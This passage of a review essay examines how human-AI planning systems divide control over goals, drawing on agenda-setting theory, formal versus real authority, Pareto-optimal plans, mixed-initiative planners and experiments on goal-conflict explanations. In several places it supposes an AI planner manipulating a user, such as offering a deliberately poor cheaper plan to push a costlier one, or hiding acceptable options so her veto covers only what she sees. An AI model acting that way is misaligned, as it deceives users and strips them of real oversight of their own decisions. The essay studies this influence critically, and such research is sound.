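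The 1978 model covers a single vote in which the official knows everyone's preferences and cannot change the fallback. A visitor, by contrast, can ask for another plan, and a planner may be able to make her fallback worse, for example by taking so long that the other restaurants fill up.

More rounds of proposals do not necessarily protect the people who vote on them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, model an agenda setter who adapts each proposal to the result of the previous vote. If preferences meet a condition that holds in many realistic settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when the voters are sophisticated. This might matter for a group of friends planning a trip together, but it doesn't apply to a visitor on her own, who can refuse any step that would leave her worse off.

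Groups also have to decide how many people must agree. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) describes a game in which a language model plays three representatives, one of whom makes the final offer before all three vote. The researchers record "harmful exclusion" when the chosen plan gives any group less than its fallback. Two groups can impose such a plan on the third under majority rule, but not if the vote must be unanimous. Because a language model plays every role, the game cannot show how people would vote.

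Unlike voters in a referendum, a visitor can also type "make it $40". But people often rely on a proposer because they lack the time or expertise to find options themselves, as Kartik and colleagues point out. A planner could answer her request with a poor $40 day that makes the $80 one look attractive. The example treats every budget as equally well spent, so it can't capture this or show how a cap or a menu affects plan quality.

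The example also assumes that her ideal stays at $40. If the $80 plan changed her ideal to $80, the model would have to treat her as a different person, one who now gets exactly what she wants.

### Formal and real authority

The visitor in the budget example understands the plan she approves, but people often know much less about a plan they approve than whoever proposed it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

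In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent recommends one. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one would be very bad for the principal, so she won't pick at random. She learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

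*U* = *E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α · *B* − *g*(*E*)

If she is informed, she chooses her best project and gets *B*. If only the agent is informed, she approves its recommendation, because an average of α*B* is better than nothing. The last term is the cost of investigating. She investigates up to the point where

(1 − α*e*) · *B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side is what she gains from being informed, and the right side is the added burden of investigating a little more. The gain shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or more closely aligned with her, so she investigates less.

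Suppose the best possible day is worth 100 points to the visitor. Her planner finds the day that ranks highest by its own criteria 90% of the time, and that day is worth 70 points to her on average. If she approves whatever it proposes, she can expect 0.9 × 70 = 63 points. Researching the options herself would guarantee her the best day, a gain of 37 points. If a better planner always found its top-ranked day, and that day was worth 90 points to her, the gain would be only 10. If the research takes time and effort worth 20 points to her, she should do it with the weaker planner and skip it with the better one.

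Approving without checking can therefore be sensible, but only if she judges the planner correctly. If she mistakes the weaker planner for the better one, she skips the research and gives up 17 points on average. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people may start deferring to AI systems that seem more competent than they are, which gives those systems informal authority.

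Aghion and Tirole identify circumstances that shift more real authority to the agent. A principal who supervises too many activities has little time to learn about each one, and a principal who must decide urgently investigates less before approving. By analogy, someone who has to approve forty steps of a plan, or whose hotel offer expires in ten minutes, would probably check less.

Several researchers have applied the distinction to AI. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system can gain real authority over a company's decisions by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, similarly argue that approval in research is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise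 it risks becoming a formality. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI systems perform together. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it in real scientific work.

In this model, the uninformed principal loses all control only because approving the agent's favourite is never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the agent's possible projects would harm her, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until she sees that proof. Similarly, a visitor could refuse to approve any booking until the planner shows her the cancellation terms. She would need to know which harm to ask about and be able to verify the answer, but she would not need to understand the whole plan.

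Aghion and Tirole's conclusion that a principal can gain from being too busy to interfere probably does not apply to software. They reason that a human employee works less hard at finding good projects if he expects his boss to overrule him. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such theories largely predate modern AI and do not include an AI model among the decision-makers. If an AI planner searches just as thoroughly however often the principal overrules it, she has no such reason to avoid interfering, and her lack of time is only a disadvantage.

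### Pareto-optimal plans and when to state preferences

A planner can also look for good plans without deciding how much each goal is worth. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The planner can keep only the plans that no other available plan dominates, which are called Pareto-optimal.

| Day | Sights | Hours of rest | Hours with a friend |
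|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the planner counts only sights and rest. Day B then dominates day C, since it has more sights and just as much rest. The other four days are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another means giving up either sights or rest. The choice among them depends on what matters more to the visitor, which she can say before, after or during the search.

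If she states her weights before the search, the planner can return a single day. Let *w* be the weight she puts on each sight and 1 − *w* the weight she puts on each hour of rest. The planner picks the day with the highest score:

score = *w* · sights + (1 − *w*) · rest

Day A wins if *w* is above 0.67, day B if it is between 0.43 and 0.67, and day E if it is below 0.43. A visitor who answers 0.45 gets five sights, while one who answers 0.40 gets only one. Few people could state their preferences so precisely, and the experiments Slovic reviewed suggest the wording of the question would affect the answer.

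Day D never ranks first under any weights she chooses, even though it is Pareto-optimal. She can select it by stating requirements instead, because it is the only day with at least two sights and at least four hours of rest. But requirements can also rule out every day, as they would if she asked for four sights and four hours of rest. Each is possible separately but not together, so planning researchers would call the pair a minimal unsolvable goal subset.

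If she waits until after the search, she can see what is possible before deciding what she values. That suits people like the Mars rover scientists in Smith's account, who worked out what their goals were worth by examining options. With five candidate days, she can look at the whole Pareto-optimal set, but a real planner may find thousands of Pareto-optimal plans and have to choose which to show her. The coverage condition applies again here, because she wouldn't see the trade-off if the planner showed her four days that all resembled day A.

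Stating preferences during the search takes less effort. The planner shows one day, she asks for more of something, such as rest, and it finds another. But the first day it shows can affect which day she accepts, even if her standard stays the same. Suppose she'll accept the first day that has at least two sights and three hours of rest. If the planner starts with day A and adds rest, she stops at day B, which has five sights. If it starts with day E and adds sights one step at a time, she stops at day D, which has two.

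### Who lists the dimensions

Whenever the visitor states her preferences, somebody has already decided which dimensions to compare. Day C is the only day that includes time with a friend, so it becomes Pareto-optimal if that time counts as well as sights and rest. If the planner leaves that dimension out, it discards day C before she sees it, and no weighting of sights and rest will make the planner offer it.

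Adding every dimension anyone can think of doesn't solve the problem, because each added dimension makes it harder for one plan to beat another on all of them. Eventually almost every plan is Pareto-optimal, and the planner again has to choose which to show. The planner also decides which plans to generate and how to measure each dimension, such as whether an hour on a tour bus counts as rest.

*Towards Selection as Power* (2026) describes this kind of control formally. An AI agent shows a person a subset *S* of all the acceptable options *Y*. If the agent alone determines *S*, it can exclude acceptable options, rank the others and shape the reasons it gives for them. It keeps this power even if the person can veto its actions, because she can only veto what she sees.

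A planner may also apply weights that nobody stated. Park had language models rank the groups affected by a business decision and calculated the weight each group received. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which developers adjust a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The training changed which groups the model favoured but did not make it neutral between them.

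Stating different weights might not be enough to override the built-in ones either. Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour must move to reverse a recommendation, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The minimum distance is 0.51 if the model favours an option 90% of the time under neutral wording, and 1.61 if it does so 99% of the time. Park studied business decisions, so it is an open question whether travel planners have equally firm defaults about sights and rest.

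This comparison also requires a fixed list of dimensions. If the visitor remembers her friend only after seeing day B, the planner needs to add that dimension and compare the days again, including those it discarded.

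## Reports from mixed-initiative planning systems

In the bargaining models, a person can only refuse a proposal or choose from the planner's options. Researchers have also built mixed-initiative systems, which let people do more. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from their builders' own reports, which explain how the software works and sometimes how well a group of users managed with it.

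*The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search* (2022), a study of chat assistants that help pairs of people search together, distinguishes dialog-level from task-level initiative. One party takes dialog-level initiative when it takes control of the conversation to support the other's current goals, and task-level initiative when it does so to influence or alter those goals. For example, a travel planner that asks when a visitor arrives is taking dialog-level initiative, while one that urges her to see the cathedral is taking task-level initiative.

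But the distinction depends on intent, and a planner that fills in an 08:00 start without notice can change someone's goal unintentionally. For a planning system, it is easier to check who could add, change or drop a goal than to check intent.

### Who could change a goal

Four early systems differed in how they divided objective-setting between people and software. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a University of Rochester program that helped a manager route trains between cities. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* covers a University of Edinburgh system that supported command and control. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes a system that the research institute SRI International built with special operations missions in mind. NASA's MAPGEN planned the activities of the Mars Exploration Rovers.

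| System | Who set the goals | Who could change or drop them | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS-95 | The manager, in conversation | The manager; the program could remove softer constraints | Drafted routes and warned of delays |
| O-Plan | A "task assignment" user, from a menu | A separate "planner" user and the program could both add or relax constraints on the plan | Filled in the plan and checked it for consistency |
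| PASSAT | The user, in a sketch or from templates | The user, who could drop tasks and override constraints | Completed sketches and flagged problems |
| MAPGEN | Scientists, through priorities | Scientists changed priorities; operators set constraints | Scheduled the activities |

Of these systems, O-Plan most clearly separated setting a task from planning it. The task-assignment user chose what the system should achieve. The planner user was responsible for finding a suitable plan, and could select alternatives, restrict the program's options and check the result against the task's requirements. Tate considered the first user's work strategic, meaning that it involves deciding what to do, largely by comparing options, and the second's tactical, meaning that it involves deciding how to do it.

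The planner user and the program worked on the tactical part as equals. O-Plan represented a plan as a set of constraints, and a shared agenda listed the open issues. Either party could settle an issue or leave it for the other. Tate wanted people to grant authority explicitly and in small portions. For example, a commander might let the system plan the deployment phase of one named option, or carry out only that option's mobilisation phase. O-Plan had only a simple form of this at the time.

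This separation kept the program from choosing the task, but the objective could still be influenced in two other ways. First, a domain expert defined the limits of the application in advance, so a commander whose aim was missing from the menu had to pick the nearest one. Second, when the program asked the planner user to settle an open choice and the user declined, Tate's specification had the program choose automatically. If that choice affected how the plan weighed speed against cost, the program decided part of the objective.

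O-Plan's design also made it possible to record who was responsible for each change to a plan, and some versions of the Edinburgh planners did so. Tate wanted this record to help people revise plans and relax constraints later. Molinaro and colleagues propose a similar record for goals.

On the rover mission, scientists supplied priorities, operators supplied constraints, and MAPGEN scheduled the activities. The scheduler could still influence judgements of value, although this division formally left them all to the scientists. Smith reported that the scientists had worked out what each observation was worth by proposing options and examining them. A schedule that leaves out a low-priority observation gives them another option to examine, and it could lead them to rank that observation differently. The influence of such a scheduler therefore depends partly on whether scientists see its results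 while they can still change their priorities.

*RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) groups MAPGEN with the TRAINS project as systems in which the planner is "in the driver's seat" and people advise it. That phrase describes who produces the steps, but in both, people still supplied the goals. A planner can therefore write nearly all of a plan while having little influence over its purpose. Conversely, a program that contributes one early suggestion may change the purpose of a plan that a person then writes alone.

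### Planning from a draft

TRAINS-95 shows in detail how a draft can help people work out what they want. The manager could speak, type or click on a map of rail connections. The program followed a cycle of four steps:

1. Identify the goal under discussion.
2. Collect constraints and preferences.
3. Produce a solution as soon as it can do so efficiently.
4. If the manager criticises the solution, return to step 2; if the manager accepts it, move on to the next goal.

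Ferguson and colleagues at Rochester argued that a group works more efficiently if someone puts forward a concrete proposal for the others to criticise, as committees often do when they draft a new policy. They called this approach "look then leap". Many planning systems of the time instead postponed each choice for as long as possible to avoid having to undo it.

In one recorded session, the manager needs trains in Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, and asks the program to send the train in Chicago to Detroit. The program draws a route through Toledo, then warns that bad weather there will add five hours. The manager accepts the delay and turns to Syracuse. This time the program prompts the manager for a route, and the manager suggests going via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program draws a line that also passes through Cincinnati and warns of construction there. The manager replaces Pittsburgh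 with Buffalo, which avoids the construction.

Ferguson and colleagues explain that the program pointed out a problem with its own route because nobody had told it how to evaluate a plan, including whether time mattered. It reported the five-hour delay at Toledo and left the manager to weigh it. A planner that treated speed as important would have avoided Toledo without mentioning it, and the manager would never have had to consider how much a delay mattered.

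Still, the manager was reacting to a route that the program had picked more or less arbitrarily. The researchers had deliberately weakened its route planner so that people would have to work with it. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops, and it chose among the possible paths at random. Once the route was on the map, the manager could accept it in two words, but changing it took more. It is unclear from the session whether the manager didn't care about five hours or cared a little but not enough to object.

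Ferguson and colleagues expected goals to change during planning. They describe a manager's goals as poorly specified, shifting with preferences and concerns, and generally impossible to extract beforehand. A manager may even reject a plan without saying why. To find out what people talk about when they plan together, the team informally analysed an hour of conversation between people solving problems.

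| What people were doing | Share of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or comparing options | 25% |
| Suggesting courses of action | 23% |
| Establishing the state of the world | 13% |
| Clarifying or confirming what someone meant | 13% |
| Discussing how to solve the problem | 10% |
| Summarising courses of action | 10% |
| Identifying problems or alternatives | 7% |

Less than a quarter of the talk added or refined steps in the plan. One hour is too little to establish the exact proportions, but it suggests that a finished itinerary leaves out most of the discussion that produced it. A planner that returns only a list of steps doesn't help the person make the comparisons that took up the largest share of the conversation.

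### Preferences that a planner drops or misreads

When a person adds a condition to a plan, the planning system may drop another. If a TRAINS-95 manager asked to go through a particular city, the program added that constraint and could remove softer ones, such as a preference for avoiding congested cities. It then looked for a route that met the remaining constraints and preferably changed the existing plan as little as possible. This was a sensible way to repair a route, but it let the program select which of the manager's soft goals to give up.

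PASSAT alerted users to such losses. It stored soft goals as "advice", for example that a mission should use no more than three landing zones, or that each should be within a mile of the hostage site. When a step in the developing plan would violate the advice, the program notified the user and added the violation to a list of open issues. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes a later tool that goes further by listing the smallest sets of goals that no single plan can achieve.

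PASSAT users could also overrule the program by dropping a task, inserting one of their own or telling it to disregard a constraint. Myers and colleagues write that a user might disregard a constraint because they have newer information, know that it is too strict for the situation, or want to see what would happen without it. When a variable such as a location needed a value, PASSAT showed the values that met every relevant constraint, but the user could enter a different one.

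Users could also start with a rough outline that mixed broad and detailed tasks. PASSAT generated ways to complete the outline, and the user chose one to continue with. Because a person's outline may not fit anything in the program's library, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003), in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, dropped the assumption behind earlier sketching tools that at least one legal completion existed. When an outline didn't fit, PASSAT identified the problems and possible repairs, and the user decided among them.

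Starting from a sketch lets the user set the plan's purpose first, which starting from a finished draft does not. But PASSAT's template library could still add to the user's aims. The templates contained standard procedures and cases from earlier plans, and each template had its own subtasks and constraints. A user who picked a template for one task also adopted what its writer considered normal for that kind of mission. The new subtasks appeared on the agenda, where the user could drop them, but a user with a long agenda might not question each one.

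Even when the user edits a plan directly, the program has to interpret the edit. Tate reproduces an example from the AI researcher Drew McDermott's meeting notes. A program schedules C-5A aircraft, the largest transport planes in the fleet, to carry rations. The user likes the rest of the plan but wants to keep these planes free for bulky loads, so she crosses them out. The program can treat this as a stronger preference or as a ban.

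Suppose the program chooses the schedule with the fewest penalty points. Using C-5As for rations adds 5 points, while the best schedule without them has 20 because some deliveries arrive late. If crossing out the planes raises their penalty to 15, the program still assigns them because 15 is less than 20, and the user cannot see why. If crossing them out instead bans the planes, the program will choose the other schedule whether its late deliveries add 20 points or 200. The user may then get a much worse plan without realising that her edit caused it.

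McDermott doubted that ordinary users could solve this by adjusting the penalties. Tate suggested treating the edit as a separate option. The program would exclude C-5As from carrying rations in that part of the plan, show the consequences, and consider other options if this one was impossible. The user could then compare the results before deciding how much she minded using C-5As this way. Tate would apply the edit only to this plan, and would give the user a simple way to say if she disliked using C-5As for rations in general.

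As with the cook who rejected the cream sauce, the edit shows what the person does not want in the plan but not why. Recent agents such as *Cocoa* (2024) and Microsoft's Magentic-UI also let people edit plans, so their developers have to decide how far each edit should apply.

### Moving goals instead of steps

Most planning programs search through possible actions, either forward from the current situation or backward from the goal. Showing this search to users leads them to think about steps. Cox and Zhang (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, proposed an interface that lets users think about goals instead. Users place goals in a visual representation of the problem and assign resources to them. When conditions change, they can shift a goal along various dimensions. The software may still search for steps in the background, but users do not need to understand how.

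Cox and Zhang compared users' performance under the two models of planning and found that many users did better by manipulating goals. This is one of the few experiments in this literature to compare two ways of dividing the work between a person and a planner. It supports the idea that people can plan well by adjusting their goals while software handles the steps, though Cox and Zhang reported this advantage for many users rather than for everyone.

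An interface built around goals might help when time is short. Suppose the visitor wants four sights and a two-hour lunch in a day that has room for only three sights. In an interface built around steps, she could spend an hour reordering the stops and replacing walks with taxis and still fail, because she needs to change what she wants from the day. In one built around goals, she could make that change directly by dropping a sight or shortening lunch.

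The users' better performance is evidence about how well they planned. It does not show that their final goals were more their own, because an interface could improve performance while steering people towards goals that are easy to achieve. Cox and Zhang describe planning as moving goals until the available resources and the constraints of a changing environment are in balance. On this view, people normally respond to a shortage by adjusting their goals. The display has some influence over how they do this, because users can shift a goal only along the dimensions it provides. If the visitor's display has a slider for the number of sights but none for how rushed she feels, she will probably solve her problem by changing the number of sights.

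On the other hand, people can notice an explicit change of goal more easily than one hidden in a list of steps. The visitor who reduces four sights to three knows that she has given one up. If a planner had dropped the fourth sight while repairing her schedule, she might not have found out until the end of the day. Goal manipulation could therefore lead people to change their goals more often but planners to change them unnoticed less often, and an experiment would have to record both effects.

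### When people propose and the program criticises

In two systems from Arizona State University, people wrote the plan and the program commented on it, the reverse of the usual order. RADAR supported a fire chief responding to a fire in a city. AI-MIX guided groups of online workers planning tours for someone else.

In RADAR, the chief chose a goal from a list and began with an empty planning panel. Grover and colleagues represent the plan as three parts in sequence:

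π = πₑ ∘ πₕ ∘ πₛ

The first part of the plan, πₑ, contains the actions the chief has already sent out for execution. The second, πₕ, contains the actions the chief proposes to take next. The third, πₛ, contains any further actions needed to achieve the goal. The program could suggest ways to finish the plan and check the chief's actions. For example, calling an ambulance to a site requires an available ambulance at the hospital and a road between the hospital and the site. The program could also list landmarks, which are conditions the plan has to achieve on the way to the goal. The chief was free to ignore them.

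The empty panel removes one source of influence, because the chief starts without a draft to accept. The researchers also chose not to let the program collect information and then hide whatever it classified as irrelevant. But the goal list still limits the chief. If it offers only "extinguish the fire" and the chief would rather let an empty warehouse burn and protect the houses next to it, every later check and suggestion will serve the wrong goal. The chief's freedom depends on how well the list covers what chiefs might want, as with the menus of plans in the formal models.

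The chief and the program may also have different models of the situation, so a suggestion that is best under one can be poor under the other. RADAR can explain the facts behind its suggestion, for example by telling a chief who hasn't heard that a road is closed, and the chief can give feedback that corrects the program's model. Grover and colleagues see this exchange as a way to bring the two models together. But the program's model may lack some of the chief's preferences, and its criticism of a plan could then reflect that gap more than any mistake in the plan.

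The researchers tested this kind of support with iPass, a similar system that helps graduate students plan their course of study. They compared versions with different features and found that checking plans and suggesting actions reduced planning time and improved satisfaction, compared with expert human planners who had no support. These results favour critique as a design, at least for speed and satisfaction. They are weaker evidence for firefighting, where the stakes are higher and the situation can change in minutes.

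The study also leaves open whether the suggestions changed the students' goals. Course planning would be a good setting to test this, because a suggestion that fills a gap in a student's timetable might also draw the student towards a different specialism. A shorter planning time would not show whether this had happened.

In AI-MIX, a person called the requester described a tour and could set limits on its cost and duration. Workers suggested activities, each with a description, a cost and a duration, and could criticise one another's suggestions. The program interpreted the suggestions, extracted subgoals, and raised alerts when the plan broke a constraint or left something out. Once the subgoals and constraints were settled, the program generated a complete schedule. Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues (2017), in *Herding the Crowd*, call this "reversed mixed initiative planning", because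 the program guides people who do the planning themselves.

Manikonda and colleagues tested versions of AI-MIX with increasing amounts of support, both on Amazon's crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk and on their own platform. Support that went beyond checking simple constraints improved the crowd's performance. They also summarise results from an earlier crowd-planning system, Mobi, in which simple alerts led to better plans for the same money and helped crowds reach a set standard of quality in far fewer steps.

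These comparisons of plan quality give a reason to use automated critique even when a program has too little information to write the plan itself. But alerts also direct people's effort. AI-MIX could check cost and duration automatically, but it had limited information about the requester's preferences. If a requester asks for a quiet tour under $100, the price can trigger an alert, but the noise may not. Workers who respond to alerts would then spend more effort on the price, even if the requester cares more about quiet.

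The rules for ending planning raise a related problem. In the general design that AI-MIX follows, planning can stop when the requester's original goal has been met to a satisfactory standard, which usually requires the requester's judgement. It can also stop when no alerts remain and every subgoal has at least one action supporting it. This second rule can end planning before the requester has decided whether the plan is any good. Also requiring the requester's approval would prevent that, but approval alone is weak protection if the requester sees only one finished plan.

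Other people can also introduce goals into a plan. CrowdPlan, another crowd-based system, had no automated planner. Its workers broke a broad mission down into goals such as "stop smoking" and "eat healthier food". The person who posted the mission could receive aims that strangers had chosen, so having people do the planning does not necessarily let the person who asked for help set the objectives.

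### What the builders measured

The TRAINS-95 evaluation shows the value and limits of such reports. Sixteen undergraduates who had never used the system watched a two-minute training video and worked through five scenarios. They completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions, or 91%. They took only 68% as long with speech as with a keyboard, even though the program recognised only about three-quarters of what they said. The routes they planned took about as long to travel with either input method.

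The evaluation showed that beginners could plan routes in conversation with a program, which was not obvious in 1996. It compared speech with typing, but did not compare drafting early with drafting late, or a program that proposes with one that waits, so it cannot show whether the "look then leap" method improved the plans. It also could not test the claim that goals change during planning, because the program generated the destinations and the only goal a manager could have was to get trains to them.

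Tate and the PASSAT team reported no user trials, but their papers are useful for the reasons behind each design and for problems that an experiment might miss, such as the C-5A example. NASA used MAPGEN to plan for rovers on Mars, which shows that its division of work was practical under real deadlines and that NASA trusted it enough to depend on it. There was no comparison, so MAPGEN's use does not show what the scientists would have prioritised with another planner.

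Few conventions prompted researchers to measure changes in objectives, either. *Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning* (Tecuci, Boicu and Cox, 2007) offered a framework for comparing assistants by task, control, awareness, communication, personalization, architecture and evaluation. Researchers could examine changes in objectives under several of these headings, but none is specifically about such changes.

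A study of library databases from the same year shows that such a measure was possible. Hider (2007), in *Search goal redefinition through user‐system interaction*, used logs from the search service FirstSearch. He coded successive queries in each session by how their concepts were related, and built indices of how far people had redefined their goals. He then compared databases and looked for features that might explain the differences. The indices measure goal changes only indirectly, because a new query can reflect a better choice of words rather than a new goal.

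The Rochester team could have tried something similar, because TRAINS-95 could log and replay every message between its components. A researcher could have coded which constraints managers stated before they saw a draft and which they added afterwards. The program also chose its short routes at random, which provided part of an experiment. If managers shown a slow first route then tolerated more delay on later routes than managers shown a fast one, the draft would have changed how much they valued time.

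## Experiments that show users which goals conflict

The managers who tested TRAINS-95 had destinations their trains could reach, so they didn't have to choose which goals to give up. People often have more goals than one plan can meet, and someone then has to decide which to drop. Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and their colleagues have built tools that show users which of their goals conflict and let them make that decision. More than 300 people have used the tools in experiments, so there is better evidence about their effect on plan quality than for most of the earlier systems.

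### Too many goals for one plan

Planning researchers call a problem oversubscribed when there isn't enough time, money or energy to achieve every goal. In 2004, Smith pointed out that existing planners took one fixed set of goals and failed unless they could achieve all of them. A visitor who wanted to see four sights and have a two-hour lunch, on a day with room for three sights, would have received no plan.

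In oversubscription planning, every plan must achieve the hard goals and stay within a budget, but it may leave out soft goals. The usual method gives each soft goal a numerical value, called its utility, and looks for the plan with the highest total. One common version also subtracts the cost of the actions. Smith objected that this does not suit a Mars rover, because energy and data storage are not measured in the same units as the value of a photograph.

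MAPGEN began work only after the rover scientists had settled their goals. In 2012, Smith proposed using a planner earlier, while the scientists were still deciding. They would look at a draft plan, say which parts to keep, and add conditions, such as doing two activities together only if the main goals left enough energy. The planner would then revise the draft for another review. Smith noted that scientists seldom chose one whole plan over another and usually picked out parts to keep or change. Their preferences also shifted with the rover's condition and with what they discovered.

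To revise a plan this way, people need to know why it leaves something out. Smith considered "Why didn't you satisfy this preference?" a hard question for software. Answering it seemed to require making a second plan that satisfies the preference and comparing the two. But the second plan may give up things that other alternatives would keep. Eifler and her colleagues instead work out what every plan that satisfies the preference would have to give up.

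### How a conflict answers a question

In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann describe goals as plan properties. A plan property is a statement that is either true or false of a plan, such as "the blue truck visits the cafe". A minimal unsolvable goal subset is a set *G* of properties that meets two conditions:

- no plan within the budget satisfies every property in *G*;
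- for every smaller set *G*′ ⊂ *G*, some plan satisfies every property in *G*′.

The second condition means that every goal in the set contributes to the conflict. If the user gives up any one of them, the remaining goals no longer conflict.

Their example has two trucks and five packages, numbered 0 to 4. Each truck starts with three units of fuel and uses one on each section of road. The user cares about eleven properties.

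| No. | Property | Conflicts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package 0 reaches the blue house | None |
| 2 | Package 1 reaches the green house | {2, 4, 9}, {2, 6} |
| 3 | Package 2 reaches the blue house | {3, 6, 9}, {3, 8} |
| 4 | Package 3 reaches the orange house | {2, 4, 9}, {4, 6, 9, 10}, {4, 7, 9} |
| 5 | Package 4 reaches the post office | {5, 6}, {5, 7} |
| 6 | Package 4 reaches the packing station | {2, 6}, {3, 6, 9}, {4, 6, 9, 10}, {5, 6}, {6, 8, 10} |
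| 7 | The red truck avoids the road between the cafe and the packing station | {4, 7, 9}, {5, 7}, {7, 8} |
| 8 | Packages 0 and 2 travel in the same truck | {3, 8}, {6, 8, 10}, {7, 8} |
| 9 | Packages 2 and 3 travel in the same truck | {2, 4, 9}, {3, 6, 9}, {4, 6, 9, 10}, {4, 7, 9} |
| 10 | The blue truck visits the cafe | {4, 6, 9, 10}, {6, 8, 10} |
| 11 | Package 0 arrives before package 1 | None |

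Some of the ten conflicts are obvious. For example, package 4 cannot end up at both the post office and the packing station. Others depend on the map and the fuel, and would be hard to find by hand.

The user works through a loop:

1. She selects the properties that the next plan must satisfy, which the researchers call enforcing them.
2. The planner looks for a plan that satisfies them all.
3. She can ask why the plan lacks a property she cares about.
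4. She changes her selection and returns to step 2.

Suppose she enforces properties 1, 6, 8 and 9. The planner finds a plan, but the red truck uses the road between the packing station and the cafe. She asks why the truck doesn't avoid it. Three conflicts include property 7, but two of them don't apply because this plan satisfies neither property 4 nor property 5. The remaining conflict is {7, 8}, so the answer is that if the truck avoided the road, packages 0 and 2 could not travel in the same truck. She can let the truck use the road, or she can enforce property 7 and give up the shared truck. The tool shows her this trade-off but doesn't recommend either option.

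She has more to decide when a conflict involves more properties. If a plan satisfied properties 4 and 9, the conflict {4, 7, 9} would mean that she could avoid the road only by choosing to give up either package 3's delivery or the shared truck for packages 2 and 3.

The losses that the 2020 tool reports can depend on which plan she is looking at, because the tool counts properties that a plan satisfies by chance. Suppose she enforces only package 0's delivery and asks her question about the road. If the planner's first plan happens to carry packages 0 and 2 together, the answer is that she would lose the shared truck. If the plan takes package 4 to the post office, the answer is that she would lose that delivery. She asked for neither the shared truck nor the post office delivery. One person who tested the tool suggested that answers should mention only enforced properties. In a later version,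 a user in this position learns that she can add the property to those she has enforced.

### What the explanations did for plan quality

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried the tool on six planning researchers from their own group, three with explanations and three without. They gave each property a utility from 1 to 3 and asked participants to find the plan with the highest total utility within ten attempts. All three people with explanations reached 9, out of a stated maximum of 14, and took 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three without explanations, two used all ten attempts and averaged a utility of 8.5. The third quit after five attempts, which lowered the group's average utility to 7.3. Six colleagues are too few to establish much, but the trial did expose a gap in the tool. Almost all of them began by selecting goals that could not all be met together, and the tool could only answer questions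 about an existing plan.

For the main experiment, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues recruited crowd workers. The experiment covered three kinds of planning problem, with 100 participants for each, half of whom received explanations. About three-quarters of the participants worked on at least two of the three kinds. Everyone received £5 and could earn up to £2.50 more for a plan with a higher utility. The researchers tracked the best utility each person had reached during up to 30 minutes of planning.

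| Problem | Properties | Conflicts | Difference in mean utility between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: deliveries with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | Not significant at 9 minutes (p = 0.46); significant at 18 and 30 minutes (p = 0.01) |
| Parent's Afternoon: driving relatives to activities and shopping | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout (p = 0.01) |
| Rovers: collecting and sending data on Mars | 14 | 102 | Not significant at 9, 18 or 30 minutes (p = 0.16, 0.65 and 0.88) |

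Average utility was higher with explanations in all three problems. The researchers reported curves and p-values but no numerical effect size, so it is clearer that explanations helped in two of the problems than how much they helped. In Rovers, people without explanations eventually caught up. Among participants who had already used the tool on another problem, the gap in Rovers was wider but still not significant.

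Both groups had the same time limit, so the comparison includes the time spent asking questions and reading answers. In Parent's Afternoon, the explanations were worth that time from the start. In Transport, they took about 15 minutes to produce a significant advantage, which would be too long for someone who wanted to plan a Saturday in five minutes.

The researchers may have made the explanations look better than they were by removing anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question, which excluded about a quarter of first-time users. They could not filter the other group the same way because its members had no way to ask questions. If people who ignore a help feature also tend to try less hard, removing them from only one group raises that group's average. Comparing everyone originally assigned to each group would have avoided this.

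*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report by the same team, describes how people used the answers in a study with 40 participants per problem. Those who asked more questions tended to do slightly better, but with 20 people in each explanation group, the correlations of about 0.3 were not significant. Three participants were unsure whether satisfying one property in a conflict ruled out all the others or just one. Under the definition, the user needs to give up only one of the others. The researchers wrote that the property excludes all of them, which is true only in the sense that the user cannot keep them all. Users who misread a three-way conflict this way may give up a goal unnecessarily.

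When the researchers invited suggestions, many people who weren't given explanations asked for something similar. But the most common request, from 13 people, was to know the rules of the problem, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, or whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. A conflict holds only under the planner's assumptions about what is possible. If a parent knows that the music school stores guitars but the planner's model leaves this out, she may give up an activity because of a conflict that does not exist.

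### Why assigned utilities matter

Participants did not decide what mattered in any of these experiments. The 2022 researchers assigned utilities, as in the pilot, and paid people to maximise them. Eifler and Hoffmann had acknowledged in 2020 that assigning utilities contradicted their premise that people's preferences are hard to obtain and do not fit a fixed set of numbers. They did it because crowd workers have no preferences of their own about fictional packages.

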